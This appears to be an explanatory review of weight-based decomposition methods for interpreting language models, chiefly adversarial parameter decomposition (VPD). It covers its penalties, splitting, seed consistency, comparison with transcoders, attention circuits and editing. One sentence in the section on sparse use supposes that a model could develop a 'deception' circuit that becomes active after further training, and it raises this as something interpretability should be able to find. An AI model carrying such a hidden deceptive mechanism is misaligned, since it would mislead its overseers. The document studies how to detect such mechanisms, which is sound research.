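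Results on deeper toy models still varied with the random seed. Random masks also rarely hit the worst combination, a weakness that becomes more serious in larger networks. Suppose 50 unimportant subcomponents each add 0.1 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.3, because most of the effects cancel, but removing only the 50 negative ones changes it by 5.

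### Adversarial masks

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a search for such combinations. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses gradient ascent to find masks that change the output as much as possible. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances so that these masks, as well as random ones, change the output less.

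VPD also tracks the remainder, the difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents. The remainder always has an importance of zero, so the network must work without it, and a further penalty keeps it small.

The last addition is a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often. Two unrelated mechanisms can share a read or write direction, in which case their sum is still a rank-one matrix. If different inputs use the two mechanisms, keeping them together costs nothing in average importance. The new penalty is proportional to

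Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

where s_c is subcomponent c's total importance over a batch, again with each value raised to the power p. One subcomponent that is fully important on 8 tokens costs about 25, while two that are each important on 4 cost about 19 together, so the penalty favours separating them.

| Method | Parts | How it selects parts for an input | How it tests the selection | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
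| APD | Vectors that cover the whole network | Gradient attributions and a fixed k | Removes all other parts at once | Memory cost, sensitivity to k, unreliable attributions |
| SPD | Rank-one pieces of each matrix | Learned importance | Weakens other parts at random | Can miss the worst combinations |
| VPD | Rank-one pieces and a small remainder | Learned importance | Weakens other parts at random and adversarially | Fails under a longer adversarial search |

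### Why splitting should not pay

An SAE can lower its loss by splitting a general latent, because inactive latents don't affect the reconstruction. In VPD, the masks can turn unimportant subcomponents back on, so an extra subcomponent can raise the loss.

Suppose we replace a layer that copies two-dimensional activations unchanged with four rank-one pieces at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, each reading and writing along its own direction at full strength. For an input along one of these directions, the matching piece alone gives the right output. If the training data contained only these four directions, one important piece per input would seem to be enough.

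But the pieces at 0 and 90 degrees add up to the identity, and so do those at 45 and 135. All four together double the output. The remainder is therefore minus the identity. Adding the remainder would cancel the excess, but VPD requires the layer to work without it. Other masks fail too. If the input is (1, 0) and only the pieces at 0 and 45 degrees are on, the output is (1.5, 0.5), which is too long and points the wrong way.

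Halving every piece makes the total correct, but then a single piece gives only half the output it should. An input at 0 degrees now needs three pieces, all except the one at 90 degrees. The original pair at 0 and 90 degrees needs only 1.5 pieces on average for the same four inputs, so splitting makes the description longer.

The same reasoning rules out a lookup table. A decomposition could have a separate component for each training example that produces the right output by itself, plus one final component containing the rest of the weights. This decomposition would reproduce every training output without explaining anything about the network, but it fails once masks turn on components made for other examples.

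However, masking cannot rule out some splits. In the animal example, suppose a layer passes on only the "animal" feature, so its matrix is upᵀ, which equals u(p − c)ᵀ + ucᵀ. For animals other than dogs, the activation is p, so the first piece outputs u and the second outputs 0. For dogs, the activation is p + c, so the first piece outputs 0 and the second outputs u. Weakening the piece that outputs 0 never changes the layer's output, and each animal still needs exactly one piece.

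This split even lowers the frequency penalty. In a batch with 15 dogs and 15 other animals, the penalty is 30 × log₂ 31 ≈ 149 for the single piece and 30 × log₂ 16 = 120 for the pair. The result is much like absorption, with one mechanism for dogs and another for all other animals. It depends on "animal" and "dog" having equal strength whenever they occur together. If their strengths vary, most dogs need both pieces and the split no longer lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD avoids splitting "in principle", but this holds only if the strengths vary enough.

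### Counting the parts of a language model

The researchers tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, and left the embeddings as they were. (An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that contains the neurons.) They gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million. About 205 had a nonzero importance at each position in a text.

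They tested for splitting by repeating the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This count is lower than 9,972 because it excludes subcomponents that activate less than once per million tokens. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. By contrast, transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or about 32,000.

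This is good evidence that VPD does not simply use all the capacity it is given. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in toy models and in a smaller language model trained on simple stories. But a stable count does not show that the same subcomponents appear each time.

Another of their checks is less convincing. They measured what share of the parts of a small decomposition had more than one match in a larger one, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between write directions. The share was 57.0% for transcoders that imitate one layer at a time and 2.7% for VPD. However, VPD subcomponents often have no close match at all in another run, which would lower VPD's share.

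The table shows how well the parts recur when only the random seed changes. Each score is the average similarity between a part and its nearest counterpart in another run. Cross-layer transcoders have latents that contribute to several layers.

| Parts compared | Similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained to match activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained to match activations | 0.61 |
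| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

Before training, the scores for VPD were 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents, so training brings the runs closer together. The score for whole subcomponents is lower because it multiplies the similarities of the two directions. Even after training, VPD's directions recur much less reliably than the latents of transcoders trained in the usual way.

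Rotated factors could be part of the reason. Any two perpendicular directions give a valid decomposition of a two-dimensional identity map, so two runs could find the same mechanism but divide it differently. Grouping subcomponents into larger components should then make the runs agree, but the grouped components scored only 0.32. Either the grouping was poor or the runs found different mechanisms.

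Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms. They regard consistency between seeds as desirable but less important than faithfulness to the computation. If they are right, requiring the parts to add up to the weights does not solve the identifiability problem. A VPD subcomponent could then describe a real part of the computation even though other ways of dividing it are equally correct.

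### How much of the model the important parts explain

A good decomposition should let the model work with only the important subcomponents. The researchers measured the loss on new text and converted it into "pretraining compute recovered". A score of 10% means the altered model predicts as well as the original did after 10% of its training.

| Weights used | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
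| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 26.9% figure is generous because random masks leave many unimportant subcomponents partly on. The roughly 205 subcomponents that are supposed to explain each prediction recover only 11.8%. The researchers cite 10% for an SAE with 16 million latents on a single layer of GPT-4, but the measure depends on how each model was trained, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

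The adversarial results are worse. The KL divergence between the original and masked outputs was 0.83 after a search of 20 steps, 3.84 after 80, and 25.3 after 160, by which point the masked model's predictions were almost unrelated to the original's. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents have a very large effect on the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network in superposition has many inactive circuits that each add a little noise, and an adversary can choose to remove just the ones whose noise has one sign, as in the example with 100 subcomponents. They expect few such combinations to arise when someone is studying or editing a model. But they made the adversary use the same masks for all 128 texts in a batch so that it would find systematic flaws instead of noise in individual texts, which makes the failure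 at 160 steps harder to dismiss. They think much better robustness is possible.

The small number of important subcomponents also leaves out the complexity of predicting which ones are important. VPD does this with an eight-layer transformer that reads activations from the whole text. The transformer's dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times as many as the weights it helps to decompose. A subcomponent may be easy to describe, but nobody has explained how this transformer predicts that it matters on one input and not another.

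Bushnaq and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by its loss under newly found adversarial masks and by its L0 relative to the rank of the matrices. The loss with only the important subcomponents is less trustworthy, because training on it directly makes it nearly perfect without capturing more of the computation. Too strong a penalty on importance ruins the reconstruction, while too weak a penalty leaves too many subcomponents important at once. A weak frequency penalty tends to leave unrelated mechanisms combined.

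### Comparison with transcoders

VPD initially looked better than transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs, VPD raised the model's loss less at a given sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. But VPD was trained on the model's output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's activations.

When VPD and the transcoders were trained with the same output-based objective, VPD no longer clearly outperformed them. The results depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations ("clean inputs") or activations that included errors from the earlier replacements. The table shows the increase in loss.

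| Method | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders did best under the conditions they were trained for and failed badly under the others. Those trained on inputs containing errors from earlier transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for them, which the original MLPs do not do. VPD's results barely changed across conditions, which is an advantage when replacing one layer at a time or combining explanations of several layers.

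However, the test favours VPD because VPD's training masks random subsets of the matrices and so exposes it to both conditions. Training the transcoders on a mixture of clean and altered inputs would make the comparison fairer.

The two methods were also about equally interpretable. To test this, the researchers gave a language model several inputs that activated a part, mixed in one that did not belong, and had the model try to pick it out. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained on activations and better than those trained on the output, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, which hardly affected the reconstruction.

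### Mechanisms in the attention layers

The case for weight decomposition is stronger in attention layers, which move information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Researchers usually study these heads one at a time, but a mechanism may be spread across several of them. A VPD subcomponent can span all the heads in a layer.

Attention compares queries with keys to determine which earlier tokens to read. In the model's second attention layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix direct attention to recent tokens, and both have substantial weights in several heads. Ablating this query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating any other query subcomponent had little effect. This is good evidence that a single mechanism spans several heads.

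Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model closes an angle bracket after the text "< u , v". They narrowed the relevant subcomponents down to a graph of 14, though they note that the full computation is far more intricate. Ablating one of the two subcomponents with the largest direct contributions lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, ablating the other lowered it to 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. The model shifted towards other closing marks, which suggests that these subcomponents select the kind of bracket.

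Subcomponents are pieces of the weights, so researchers can edit the model by changing them. In one test, the researchers changed the write direction of a subcomponent that responds to the start of emoticons, to make the model complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and affected other text less. Fine-tuning on only 10 examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but the rest of the data more. The researchers say they chose a favourable case, so the result shows only that such edits are possible.

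### Grouping subcomponents

Because SPD and VPD split each matrix separately, a mechanism that needs several directions or layers comes out in several pieces. In toy models, researchers can group the pieces by hand. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues propose a clustering method that looks for the shortest description. It merges groups of subcomponents to reduce the cost

Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ)

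where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. A group counts as important whenever any of its members is. The first term is the cost of naming the group and the second is the cost of describing its contents. Merging therefore saves names when subcomponents are important together, but adds unnecessary contents when only one of them is.

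For two equally common subcomponents, merging lowers the cost if

α < (q / (1 − q)) × (log₂ k) / 2

where q is the chance that one is important when the other is. With 10,000 groups and α = 20, they merge if q is above about 75%. The constant α therefore has a large effect on what counts as one mechanism, and the researchers did not tune it carefully. They rarely used the clusters, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

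The method also compares importance only at the same token, so it would miss a mechanism in which a key subcomponent acts on one token and a query subcomponent on a later one, as often happens in attention. And because the clustering happens after training, the adversary can weaken the members of a group separately even if the network only ever uses them together. Clustering during training might allow shorter descriptions.

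### Dependence on sparse use

Weight decomposition assumes that each input leaves most mechanisms unused. One objection is that the most important circuits may be active on many inputs. For example, a circuit for planning or deception could be rarely active on ordinary text but active on many tokens after further training.

VPD's developers reply that it can find mechanisms in constant use. Their example is the query and key subcomponents for recent tokens, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. They concede that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if every token used all of them. If the circuits are common but not always active together, separating them should lower the loss in theory, but the developers do not know how well this would work in practice. The example is convincing for a single common mechanism, but it does not test whether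 VPD can separate overlapping ones.

### Apparent splitting and outside tests

SPD once appeared to split a mechanism. In the network with 100 functions, too strong a penalty on importance split the output matrix into about 100 subcomponents instead of 50. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that SPD's importance calculation mistakenly allowed values below zero, and therefore negative masks. Correcting the calculation removed most of the splitting. Negative values bring the average mask closer to zero, so surplus pieces disturb the output less, which may explain the splitting. The splitting also came from a stronger penalty rather than from extra subcomponents, so it did not directly contradict the claim that extra capacity goes unused.

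The closest thing to an independent test is *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, in which Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers with a new importance function and an additional loss. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that continues repeated sequences. In GPT-2 Small, they found subcomponents for concepts such as golf and basketball. This shows that researchers outside the original group can get interpretable results, but Christensen and Smith decomposed only part of GPT-2 and did not test the decomposition with adversarial masks.

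*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) calls VPD the state of the art and proposes a more scalable decomposition that also uses the activations. Neither paper repeats the test that varied VPD's capacity, so the main evidence against splitting in a language model still comes from VPD's own developers, working with one small model.
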